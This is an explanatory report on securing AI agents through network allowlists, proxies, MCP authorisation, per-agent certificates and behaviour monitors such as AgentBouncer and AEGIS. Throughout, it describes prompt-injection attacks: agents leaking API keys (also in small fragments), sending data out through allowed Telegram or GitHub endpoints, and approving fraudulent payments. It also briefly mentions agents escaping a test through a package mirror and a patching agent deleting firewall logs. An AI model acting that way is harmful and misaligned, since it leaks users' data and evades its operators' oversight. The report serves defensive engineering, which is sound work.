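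Some agents need access to more websites than anyone could list. Narasimha would send their traffic through an inspecting proxy and require a person's approval. The proxy decrypts each request to check its address, method and contents. It does this by presenting certificates from the company's own certificate authority, which the agent's software must trust. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes having to install the authority's certificate separately for the operating system and for individual programming environments, and to configure package managers to use it. The proxy can read every password that passes through it, so it needs as much protection as the gateway.

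An inspecting proxy can allow an agent to download pages with GET requests and block uploads with POST, but a GET request can still carry data out in the web address. In Lan and colleagues' example, the API key is leaked this way.

### Why rules use host names

A rule for an outside service could list its IP addresses, but Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* warns that these addresses can change frequently. When they do, the agent loses access to a service it needs. An old address may also pass to another customer of the same cloud provider, and the rule would then let the agent connect to that customer's server.

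Cilium, a network plugin for Kubernetes, can use domain names in its rules instead of IP addresses. If a rule allows `api.github.com`, Cilium intercepts the DNS reply when the agent looks up that name and allows connections to the addresses in it. If GitHub's addresses change, Cilium allows the new ones after the next lookup.

Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* explains that rules based on domain names are still enforced by IP address. Content delivery networks serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so a rule allowing one site may let the agent reach others. Some firewalls instead check the server name that a client sends, usually unencrypted, when starting a TLS connection. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, a repost of an AWS article, describes such a firewall and recommends pairing it with a DNS firewall. Malicious software can send an allowed server name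 while connecting somewhere else. A proxy avoids both problems by looking up the approved name and making the connection itself.

Wildcards need care because many platforms let customers choose their own subdomains. A rule for `*.github.io` would let an agent reach any page an attacker publishes there. The details also differ between products. In Cilium, `*.github.com` matches `support.github.com` but not `github.com`, and Cilium stores at most 50 addresses per name for each pod unless the operator raises the limit. Google Cloud's policies can resolve to at most 50 addresses and ignore answers from DNS servers outside the cluster, according to *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*.

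The standard Kubernetes NetworkPolicy cannot match host names, though Kubernetes developers have proposed adding them to cluster-wide policies. AWS announced host-name rules for its Kubernetes service, EKS, in December 2025 (*Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies*, 2025), but only for machines launched through EKS Auto Mode. Narasimha's comparison of cloud providers still lists EKS as lacking these rules, so that entry is out of date. On Auto Mode machines, AWS also filters the DNS requests themselves.

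### A Kubernetes policy, line by line

Narasimha's example policy uses Cilium to confine an agent to DNS, a gateway and one model service. A lightly adapted version reads:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  namespace: agents
  name: limit-agent-egress
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: agent
  egress:
  # DNS lookups
  - toPorts:
    - ports:
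      - protocol: ANY
        port: "53"
      rules:
        dns:
        - matchPattern: "*"
    toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        k8s-app: kube-dns
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: kube-system
  # The gateway
  - toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: "8080"
    toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace: gateway
  # The model service
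  - toPorts:
    - ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: "443"
    toFQDNs:
    - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
```

The first two lines identify this as a Cilium policy, so it has no effect on a cluster without Cilium. The `metadata` lines name it and place it in the `agents` namespace.

`endpointSelector` selects the pods in that namespace labeled `role: agent`. Once a policy with an `egress` section selects a pod, Cilium blocks all its outbound traffic except what the pod's policies allow. This policy doesn't cover agents deployed without the label, so Narasimha also applies a default-deny policy to the whole namespace.

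Three outbound rules follow, each under a `#` comment. The first lets the agent send DNS queries to the cluster's DNS server on port 53, over UDP or TCP. The `dns` lines make Cilium read these queries, which it must do to map host names to addresses. The second rule lets the agent connect on port 8080 to any pod in the gateway's namespace. The third allows encrypted connections to one address for Amazon Bedrock, the service that runs the model.

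The policy gives the agent no route to the Kubernetes control interface, the metadata address or the rest of the internet. To restart a service, the agent has to send a request to a tool server behind the gateway, which holds the necessary credentials and can reject the request.

Two changes would make the policy stricter. The pattern `"*"` permits every lookup, so the agent could still leak data through DNS. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* describes rules that allow only particular names, so the operator could list just the gateway and the Bedrock address. The operator should test this shorter list before enforcing it, because pods often try several variants of a name and some software gives up after one refusal. The agent also calls Bedrock directly, which bypasses the gateway's checks on model calls. If the gateway makes those calls instead, the operator can delete the last rule, and the agent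 needs no outside destination.

Narasimha has not measured how well the design works or how much it slows agents down.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. They ran on OpenClaw and could execute shell commands, query databases and send web requests. An unrestricted outbound connection was a legal risk as well as a technical one, because leaking patient data could violate US health privacy law.

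The design gives each type of agent its own list of permitted destinations. The table shows each list and one way data could still leave through those destinations.

| Agent type | Permitted destinations | A remaining way out |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | `api.anthropic.com`, `api.github.com`, `api.linear.app` | A GitHub repository that an attacker controls |
| Operations | `api.anthropic.com`, `hooks.slack.com`, `api.telegram.org` | An attacker's own Slack workspace or Telegram bot |
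| Security audit | All the fleet's machines, Google Cloud's metadata endpoint, `api.anthropic.com` | Another machine in the fleet with looser rules |

The operations list is the weakest. Anyone can create a Telegram bot, and a program sends messages through it by including the bot's token in a request to `api.telegram.org`. Injected text could supply an attacker's bot token, and the firewall would allow the request because its destination is permitted.

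All three lists include Anthropic's own API, but the fleet called Claude through Amazon Bedrock, so the lists would have cut the agents off from their model unless the company also planned to change providers.

The design also keeps credentials away from the agents. A second container, called a sidecar, runs beside each agent and holds the API keys. The agent sends its model request to the sidecar at a local address, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse the sidecar while in control, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can similarly give a command a placeholder and have the sandbox's proxy insert the real credential on requests to approved hosts.

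Maiti's sidecar proxy also limits destinations, request rates and message size, but the agent may be able to avoid these limits. Containers in a Kubernetes pod share one network address, and a network policy applies to the whole pod. A rule that lets the sidecar reach GitHub therefore also lets the agent connect to GitHub directly, using any token it has found. Running the proxy in a separate pod or adding a firewall rule tied to the agent's user account would prevent this.

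The company used another AI agent to audit the fleet. On 11 March 2026, the agent reported four serious findings on three machines. One machine had 12 credentials in a shell configuration file and a credentials file that every account on the machine could read. Another also had a file that every account could read, and a third had exposed a Bedrock key. The company fixed all four that day but left several less serious findings open, mostly files containing tokens. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

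The audit covered credentials, file permissions and differences in configuration, but nobody tried to send data out, so these results don't show whether the outbound rules work. Maiti's abstract describes the four-layer design as deployed, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". The machines then in service had logging and DNS filtering but no per-agent allowlists. Maiti also refers to a 90-day deployment, but the dates in the paper span about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March.

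Maiti argues from the design, rather than from a test, that it directly mitigates nine of eleven attack patterns from earlier research. The nine appear to include one that Maiti's own table lists as harmless behaviour needing no defence.

The decision to let security-audit agents reach the metadata endpoint is questionable. However, a program on a Google Cloud machine can get a temporary token there instead of keeping a permanent key on disk, which is useful because the audit repeatedly found exposed permanent keys. On Google's Kubernetes service, pods that use the platform's identity system also get their tokens through this endpoint, so an operator cannot always block it.

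But the endpoint gives the agent a raw credential, which the sidecar was supposed to prevent. The audit agent is also a particularly bad place for a credential because it can log in to all nine machines and it reads files that other agents have written, any of which could contain injected instructions. Its allowlist would keep it from sending a token straight to an attacker's website, but it could copy the token to another machine in the fleet.

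Maiti recognises that the audit agent is the fleet's most valuable target, restricts its cloud permissions and keeps logs that the agent cannot alter. Maiti also suggests eventually replacing it with ordinary scanning software, which seems the better choice because finding readable files and exposed keys rarely requires a language model. If the company keeps the agent, a small conventional program could fetch the token and make the few cloud requests the audit needs, and a rule could block the agent from the endpoint.

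### What gets through an allowlist

The problem with Telegram is common, because many useful sites accept uploads from anyone with an account. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, compared eight set-ups for evaluating coding agents, including their own, and found that none fully prevented agents from misusing permitted network access. In the OpenAI test incident of July 2026, agents got out through a package mirror they were allowed to use.

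More specific network rules give better protection. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, can limit a rule to one host, port, program, HTTP method and path, according to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound*. Such a rule could let an agent read issues in the company's own GitHub repository and nothing else on GitHub. A proxy that supplies the credential itself gives similar protection if it removes any other credential from the request.

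Package registries are especially hard to exclude because programming tasks constantly need them, but they hold so much that allowing one may defeat the purpose of an allowlist. In *Avalon-M1*, the trainers wanted coding agents to fix bugs without copying the published fix. The public registry for the Go language would serve any later version of the same project, including the fix, and copies of the project under other owners' names contained the same code. The trainers had to put rules blocking every such path ahead of the rule that allowed the registry.

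A long allowlist can leave an agent many ways to get what it needs. Davidovich and colleagues tested a list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. The standard solutions to their 89 tasks needed 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the list. Yet the missing domains alone made only one task impossible, because an agent could get equivalent files for the others from allowed sites. This is convenient for developers, but an agent under an attacker's influence could use the same alternatives. An internal mirror containing only reviewed packages gives agents much narrower access. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* can redirect registry requests to mirrors or fixed snapshots, though some of its traffic still reaches outside services.

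Because the traffic is encrypted, a simple filter cannot distinguish an agent downloading a manual from one uploading a customer list. Checking only the start of a connection is not enough either, because one connection can carry many requests. Gopalakrishna demonstrated this with a harmless request followed by one that carried stolen data. A program that read the agent's text just before encryption caught the second request without decrypting any network traffic. The demonstration used a placeholder classifier, so it does not show how accurately a real one would separate harmless requests from harmful ones.

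A filter that can read every request may still miss data sent in small pieces. Lan and colleagues injected text that told the agent to split a key into four-character fragments and send each in a separate request. Sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of these runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent the key whole. The attack also failed more often, because the small model running the agent lost track of the steps. The operator has to examine an agent's requests together to catch this kind of attack.

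Finally, developers ask for exceptions. Maiti mentions temporary access during development as one difficulty of running the fleet. Each exception may be sensible by itself, but an agent that gains one file-sharing site and two messaging services in a year has a very different allowlist from the one somebody approved. As with segmentation rules, each exception needs an owner and an expiry date, and it should apply to only one task. A log-only mode like the one in *Avalon-M1* can show which entries a task needs.

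### Strict allowlists or broad access with monitoring

The best argument for a strict allowlist is that injected text, however persuasive, cannot change what it blocks. Lan and colleagues tested each defence in 30 runs. With no defence, every run leaked data. A warning in the system prompt reduced the share of runs that leaked to 67%. Marking web content as untrusted made no difference on its own, but combining it with the warning reduced the share to 57%. With a domain allowlist, the agent still tried to send the data in every run, but every attempt failed.

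The zero is unsurprising because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. They did not test leaks through an allowed site or through DNS. The more useful result is that the model kept trying to send the data, so an operator who relied on the prompt alone would have lost it in more than half of the runs.

A strict list can also make an agent less useful. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents under increasingly tight restrictions. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the success rate was 72.5% with no restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights, and 65.1% under the full policy, which added the 205-domain list, a mostly read-only file system and tighter limits on privileges. Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The domain list can account for at most part of the last 1.8 points, although a shorter list would probably lower the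 success rate more.

The financial cost rose more sharply for some agents than for others. One set of the 89 tasks cost about $46 with Grok 4.5 when it was unrestricted, $82 without administrator rights and $123 under the full policy. The increase for GPT-5.6 Luna was only 16%. Blocked agents rarely gave up. Runs with at least one blocked connection averaged 10.5 of them, and in two tasks studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds. An operator can predict some of these effects by running a known solution to a typical task under the proposed rules. The success rate fell by 15.8 percentage points on tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, compared with 2 points on the rest.

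Broad access makes most sense when nobody can list the destinations in advance, as with an agent that researches unfamiliar subjects. Joos and Pradel (2026) argue in *AgentBouncer* that fixed rules are often too strict for open-ended programming work and too loose to stop attacks. Their system intercepts each file operation, process and network request. It handles common cases with fixed rules and uses a language model to judge whether each of the others is safe and necessary for the task. Unlike a list of domains, the model can allow an upload to GitHub that the user requested and refuse one that a web page requested.

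Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks, which included stealing data, destroying files and taking control of the machine. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 99.41% without protection to 10.59% with AgentBouncer, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The system added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

This is strong evidence for judging requests in context, but 36 attacks (10.59%) still succeeded. A firewall with a correct rule would have stopped any that depended on an unlisted site. AgentBouncer also blocks actions before they happen, so its results do not support monitoring that only raises an alarm afterwards. In one of the tests, a rival system detected a tool deleting a password file but stopped it only after the file was gone. An alarm about a leaked database would also come too late, because nobody can take back the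 data.

The choice should depend mainly on what private information the agent holds. An agent that handles patient records or production passwords should have a short allowlist, even if some tasks fail. One that holds nothing private can browse widely through an inspecting proxy, which still blocks internal addresses and limits the harm the agent can do to other people's systems. Contextual checks are worth adding in both cases because they can catch misuse of permitted sites.

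If a job needs both private data and the open web, the operator can split it between two agents. One browses without access to the data, and the other works with the data but cannot reach the web. The operator also needs to limit what the agents send each other, because a search request from the agent with the data could contain a customer's name, and the browsing agent's summary could contain an attacker's instructions.

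## Admitting agents to tools and to other agents

Outbound rules determine whether an agent can reach a tool server. The server then needs its own rules for whether to accept the agent and which functions the agent may call. For servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the available controls depend on whether the server runs on the same machine as the agent.

### Local and remote MCP servers

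With the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s stdio transport, the agent's software starts a local server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. This transport opens no port, so other machines cannot connect to the server. However, MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the program that started it, so a malicious one may be able to read the user's files. Operators therefore need to control which local servers people install, and should preferably run them in a sandbox.

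With the Streamable HTTP transport, a remote server accepts web requests from many agents at one path, such as `/mcp`. Some people also use this transport for servers on their own machines. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) states that a local server should listen only on 127.0.0.1 and must check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website that sent a browser's request. Without this check, a hostile web page could reach the server through the owner's browser, much as in the attack on Ray.

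### Authorisation is optional

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP, which appears to be the latest as of early December, makes authorisation optional. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), remote servers "should" follow the authorisation rules and stdio servers should not. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. A remote server that accepts everyone can therefore comply with the specification, so an operator cannot assume that an MCP server requires a login. Zhou and colleagues found that about two in five servers did not require one.

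When a server does use MCP's authorisation, an agent typically gets access in four steps:

1. The agent sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it with status code 401 and tells the agent where to find the authorisation server, which issues tokens.
2. The agent's software opens a browser, where a user logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for the tool server that the agent named in its request.
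4. The agent sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks it each time. If the token lets the agent read files but not write them, the server answers a write request with status code 403 and should name the missing permission, known as a scope.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires tool servers to reject tokens issued for any other service. To call the systems behind them, the servers must obtain a separate token and must not forward the agent's. Without these rules, a thief could use one stolen token on several services.

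A malicious tool server can use this process to attack the agent. In the first step, it can give 169.254.169.254 as the authorisation server's address, and the agent's software may then request cloud credentials from that address. Agents should therefore make these lookups through the outbound proxy that already blocks internal addresses.

Companies can also use their login service to control which MCP servers each employee may use, through an extension described in the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. When an employee leaves, the company can withdraw their access in one place.

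### Controlling individual tools at the gateway

The July release makes it easier for a gateway to control individual tools. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in announcing it, the headers of a tool call must now include the method and the tool's name, so the gateway can make a decision without reading the body:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (the agent's token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
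Mcp-Name: get_order
```

A gateway could allow this request and refuse one for `issue_refund`, even though both go to the same port and path. Clients on older versions of MCP do not send these headers, so the gateway has to read the body of each request from them or refuse the request.

An attacker who controls the agent's software could put `get_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. Tool servers must reject such a mismatch, but the operator should test this by sending one. Tool names can also arrive in Base64, an encoding that represents any data as plain characters. A gateway that compares the raw header with a list of forbidden tools would miss an encoded `issue_refund`. A list of permitted tools is safer because the encoded name would not match anything on it.

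A server can also have clients copy chosen parameters into headers. For a refund tool, clients could copy the refund amount in whole cents, which would let the gateway enforce a limit.

The release also dropped the `initialize` message that many scanners use to find MCP servers. An operator's inventory scan should now also send the new `server/discover` request.

### Identity for unattended agents

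An agent that runs overnight has nobody to approve its access in a browser. The Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an extension that gives such an agent two ways to authenticate. In the recommended method, the agent signs a short statement with its private key, and the authorisation server checks the signature against the public key it has on file. One sample program makes the statement valid for 300 seconds. In the other method, the agent sends a long-lived secret, and anyone who copies it can impersonate the agent until the operator replaces it. According to the protocol's documentation, the extension is never active by default, and the client has to support it.

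According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap of August 2026, MCP authorisation was still built around a person approving access in a browser. Its maintainers plan to add a standard way to recognise agents and tokens that work only for the holder of a matching private key. They note that, for now, existing servers often rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens.

Operators can give their agents a stronger identity without waiting for that standard. In joint guidance of 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificate and using mutual TLS for every call to a service or another agent. They also recommend a registry that links each identity to an authorised role. A service should refuse any agent or key not in the registry, even if its certificate is otherwise valid.

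The operator should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. If a running agent isn't in the registry, somebody may have deployed it without approval. An entry with no running agent may be a leftover identity that an attacker could steal and use.

The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. If a thief copies a 90-day credential at a random moment, it will have 45 days left on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. Very short lifetimes make agents depend more on the system that issues the credentials. 200 agents with five-minute credentials need only about 40 renewals a minute, but if the issuing system were down for more than five minutes, all of them would be locked out.

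The agencies recommend mutual TLS partly for "non-repudiation", meaning that a caller cannot later deny having sent a request. Mutual TLS does not really provide this, because although it proves who opened the connection, both sides then share the keys that protect the messages, so neither can use a recorded message to prove to an outsider that the other sent it. Signing authorised commands, which the agencies also recommend, does provide such proof if the operator keeps the signed commands.

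### How Agyn gives each agent a certificate

Agyn, an open-source platform that applies many of these ideas, starts a separate copy of an agent for each user and task (Benkovich and Valkov, *Agyn*, 2026). When a user sends a message, a program called the orchestrator collects the agent's secrets, requests a network identity for it and starts it in a Kubernetes pod. The agent receives its own certificate through OpenZiti, open-source software that builds an encrypted private network on top of an ordinary one.

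An agent connects to Agyn's gateway over mutual TLS. The gateway reads the agent's identity from its certificate and passes it to the services behind the gateway. Rules limit each agent to the services it needs. By default, the orchestrator stops an agent's pod and deletes its identity after five minutes of inactivity. The agent's files remain, and the next message starts a new copy with a new identity. Benkovich and Valkov give no maximum lifetime for an agent that stays busy, so a hijacked agent might be able to keep its identity by continuing to work.

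Agyn runs each MCP server in its own container beside the agent. A database password goes only into the container of the tool that needs it. As with the healthcare company's sidecar, a hijacked agent can misuse the tool but cannot copy the password.

A compromised tool cannot see the files or processes of the agent or the other tools, but all the containers in a pod share the loopback address, so it could try to connect to any port that another tool has opened there. Benkovich and Valkov's claim that a compromised tool has "no view" of the agent or the other tools is therefore too broad. The agent's connection to OpenZiti also runs through a proxy in the same pod, so a compromised tool could probably use the agent's network identity unless the operator blocks it.

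Agyn has been built, but the paper contains no measurements of its security or speed. The only evaluation is a table comparing Agyn with four other platforms on seven features, and only Agyn is marked as having all seven. A dash in the table can mean either partial support or that the authors did not know whether the platform had the feature. Both authors work for the company that makes Agyn. They say Agyn ensures that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services, but they did not attack the system to test this. They also list narrower rules about who may connect to an exposed service as unfinished work.

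### An intruder who moves between agents

A hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how several weaknesses can combine. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up customers' accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component. The agent relies on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request, so the attacker can use it to call sensitive account-management functions. The billing and refund agents are in the same poorly segmented environment, so the attacker moves on to them, steals data and manipulates payments.

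A firewall between the support agent and the billing agent would block that move if the two have no reason to communicate. But the support agent may need to send refund requests to the refund agent, and the firewall would then have to leave that path open.

The refund agent should then check the support agent as a tool server would check a client, by verifying its certificate, looking it up in the registry and confirming that its role allows it to request refunds. It should also compare the requested refund with the customer's order instead of trusting the support agent's account. An attacker who compromises one agent can also affect any agent that fully trusts it.

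When an agent creates a sub-agent, the operator should give the sub-agent its own identity and fewer permissions than its parent, and revoke both when its task ends. If the sub-agent uses its parent's certificate, the tool server cannot distinguish the two, and the operator cannot block one without blocking the other.

### A correctly identified agent can still be misled

Network checks do little to stop an attacker who persuades an approved agent to misuse its access. An agent misused this way is called a "confused deputy", and the patching agent that deleted firewall logs was one.

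In another example from the agencies, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. Suppose this tool reports delivery dates, and the attacker adds to its output an instruction to change a supplier's bank details and approve an invoice.

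If a purchasing agent obeys an instruction to make a fraudulent payment, its request comes from a permitted network segment and carries a genuine certificate. The registry lists the agent, and its token covers payments. Mutual TLS protects the fraudulent order from tampering. The log shows that the agent approved a payment, which is its normal job, so investigators may take longer to notice the fraud.

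The agencies recommend having agents prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code through attestation, in which a system provides signed evidence about its own state. The purchasing agent would pass that test too, because the attacker changed what it read and left its code alone.

MCP's documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack on tool servers that connect users to an outside service. A user approves the connection once, and the outside service records this in a browser cookie. The attacker registers a program with the tool server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service detects the cookie and skips the approval page, so the attacker's program gets access in the user's name. To prevent this, the tool server must ask the user to approve each program separately.

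### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The operator can reduce the damage by giving the agent only the permissions that its current task needs. If the purchasing agent is checking delivery dates, its token should let it read orders but not approve payments. The injected instruction then fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

MCP's process for requesting more permissions can weaken this protection. When a tool server refuses a request because of a missing scope, the agent's software may ask for that scope and try again. If the authorisation server grants it automatically, the misled agent can obtain the payment permission that the operator left out. The operator should limit the scopes each agent can obtain, and require a person to approve any that the current task doesn't need. Tool servers should also specify the required scopes when they first refuse a request, because otherwise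 the client may request every scope the server lists.

Checking every call helps when circumstances change, such as when the operator withdraws a permission after the agent has started. But if the check covers only the agent's identity and role, the fraudulent payment will pass every time. The payment system should also compare the invoice with an approved order, and the bank account with a supplier record that the agent cannot edit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact actions. They add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a misled agent could exempt its own request.

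Separating duties can make the attack harder, much as splitting web browsing from private data does. One agent could read suppliers' messages and another could make payments, with neither able to do both. The agencies suggest defining roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" and strictly limiting what passes between them. The first agent should send only fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, rather than free text. The second agent still has to check those fields, since the first may have been misled about them.

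The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This probably helps less if all the agents use the same model and read the same text, since one injected instruction might work on all of them.

These measures take work and can still fail. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. Many companies will find this too restrictive, but it is sensible advice for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment.

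### Attestation of behaviour at supercomputing centres

Another approach is to monitor whether an agent's actions fit its task. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for supercomputing centres, where many users share storage and machines. An agent there usually inherits all of its user's access, so if the user belongs to three projects, an agent working on one can also read the data of the other two.

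The AEGIS system starts with a profile that lists the files, destinations and tools the agent may use and how much data it may transfer. A person can write the profile, or a language model can draft it from the task description. A monitor in the operating system then records which files the agent accesses, which network connections it makes and which programs it runs. The monitor sends a signed summary, every second by default, to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the verifier can have the job scheduler slow the agent, remove its access to shared storage, suspend it, or end the job and cancel the agent's credentials.

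The verifier also checks for suspicious combinations of actions. If one agent writes to a shared file and another reads it soon afterwards, the two agents may be cooperating to move stolen data, even if neither action looks suspicious alone.

Li and colleagues tried four attacks on one real machine. In three, the malicious instructions came from a shared data file, another user's job on the same machine, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent placed data in shared storage for a second hijacked agent to send out. They used a separate set of scripted tests to study things that were harder to measure on the real machine.

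| | One real machine | Scripted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | All four, in three trials each | All four, or three without a list of known injection patterns |
| Time to detection | About 0.5 seconds | Not comparable |
| False alarms | Not reported | None in 42 harmless actions |
| Added load | Under 0.055% of processor time for the verifier; up to 28% longer for file operations in a worst-case test | 1.1% with 10 agents, 4.0% with 500 |

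AEGIS's list of known injection patterns is off by default, so an operator who doesn't change the settings may get the weaker result.

The detection time was half a second mostly because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took about five seconds. AEGIS detects a violation after it has happened, and the agents typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes in the half second before detection. That is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but enough for a password or an API key, so AEGIS could limit a large theft but cannot replace outbound rules.

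AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging but weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. If it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless actions, it would still raise no false alarms in 42 such actions about one time in 20. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would trigger about 70 false alarms daily, and some of them could suspend legitimate jobs.

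A data-loss filter, a file-auditing system and a strict sandbox each detected two of the same four scripted attacks, and a system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately detected none. Li and colleagues designed the attacks and built their own versions of the competing systems, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well commercial products would do. AEGIS missed the coordinated attack when they turned off its analysis of several agents together, which supports including that feature.

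AEGIS also depends on the operating system kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler being trustworthy, so an intruder with full control of the machine could defeat it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can enforce only what is in the profile. If the purchasing agent's profile allowed it to approve payments, AEGIS would not treat the fraudulent payment as a violation, and the company would still depend on the payment system to detect the wrong bank details.

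## Testing the restrictions and cutting off access

A firewall rule that has no effect usually produces no error message. Ordinary use won't reveal the problem either, because employees and agents mostly make connections that the operator meant to allow. To check that the rules work, the operator has to attempt connections they should block, which testers call negative testing.

### 11 connections that must succeed and 45 that must fail

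In the eight-component example, the rules allow 11 of the 56 possible connections. The table serves as a test plan, in which each component on the left tries to connect to each component along the top.

| From | Client | Gateway | Agent runtime | Inference server | Tool server | Vector database | Model store | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | – | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
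| AI gateway | No | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent runtime | No | Yes | – | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inference server | No | No | No | – | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server | No | No | No | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vector database | No | No | No | No | No | – | No | No |
| Model store | No | No | No | No | No | No | – | No |
| Monitoring | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | – |

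The tester should run each test on the source component itself, because a spare machine in the same subnet may have different labels, security groups or host firewall rules. On Linux, this command tries to open a TCP connection to the inference server and gives up after three seconds:

```
nc -vz -w 3 10.0.4.12 8000
```

A test connection to the inference server should succeed from the gateway and time out from the tool server. If the tool server gets "connection refused" instead, the packet probably reached the inference server and found no program on that port. In that case, the firewall let the packet through, and the tool server will be able to connect as soon as someone starts a program there. Some firewalls send refusals themselves, which can be checked in their logs.

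A timeout can also be misleading, because a connection to a crashed service fails whatever the rules are. The test suite in Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) therefore starts with a control run, in which nine pods try to reach one another with no policies in place and every attempt should succeed. The suite then adds, changes and deletes policies, and compares the full table of results with the expected one after each step. In one network plugin, this exposed a bug that kept blocking legitimate traffic after the tester had deleted every policy.

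A tester can check whether the rules are blocking a connection, without switching them off on a live system, by confirming that the same port answers a permitted source at about the same time. If the inference server can reach the model store but the tool server cannot, the rules are the likely reason. No source is permitted to connect to the client, so the tester can start a temporary listening program there and confirm that it answers locally.

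Pairs of machines that are allowed to connect need negative tests too. The gateway may connect to the inference server on port 8000, so a scan from the gateway should find that port open and none of the other 65,534. The scan should cover every port because applications can listen on ports they don't declare. Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Job*, installed 287 open-source Kubernetes applications and found 634 network misconfigurations. One packaged version of Apache Flink, a data-processing program, declared port 6121 but did not use it, and listened on port 43271 without declaring it. In Concourse, which builds and tests software, undeclared ports let any pod in the cluster send commands to the worker machines.

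Network policies were available for 101 of the applications. With them switched on, 18 still had misconfigured ports that other pods could reach. Some of these ports change number every time the program starts, so Bufalino and colleagues ran their analysis twice and compared the results. In other cases, the policy covered a pod that used the host machine's network, where such policies often have no effect.

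### Testing from outside, over IPv6 and after changes

Alongside the internal tests, the operator should repeat the inventory scans from the internet and an office laptop, and add a scan from a VPN connection. In this deployment, the internet scan should reach none of the eight components, and the office laptop scan should reach only the gateway.

The operator then needs to repeat all 56 tests over IPv6. If the services use both IPv4 and IPv6, the expected results are the same. If the operator has never set up IPv6, all 56 should fail, but some may succeed because machines often assign themselves IPv6 addresses that work within their own subnet.

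A home server needs the same test from outside. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025) examined 93.8 million home IPv6 addresses that answered a ping, and found that strangers could reach printers and databases inside home networks. More than 111,000 routers or other outward-facing devices that presented certificates from Nokia had reachable devices behind them. An owner who tests only the IPv4 address could easily miss this exposure.

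The operator should rerun the tests after every change to the network plugin, cloud accounts or rules, including rule deletions. A test run immediately after a change may be too early. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that the system cannot report exactly when a new policy takes effect, and that a pod created before the plugin has processed the policy may start unprotected. The tester should retry the forbidden connection until it fails, record how long that took, and then test a newly started pod.

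For comparison, payment card service providers that rely on segmentation to isolate card data must have people test it by attacking it at least every six months and after any change to the segmentation methods, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. That is a sensible minimum for human testers, but a script can make 56 connection attempts in a few minutes, so it can run every night.

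### Rule analysis and live probes

Cloud providers offer tools that calculate from the configuration which connections it allows. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* describes one that builds a model of the network and sends no packets. The tool displays the shortest path in the model or, if there is none, names a component that blocks the way. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer and Amazon VPC Network Access Analyzer* (2025) describes a second tool, which can search for any path from a web application to the internet that bypasses the firewall.

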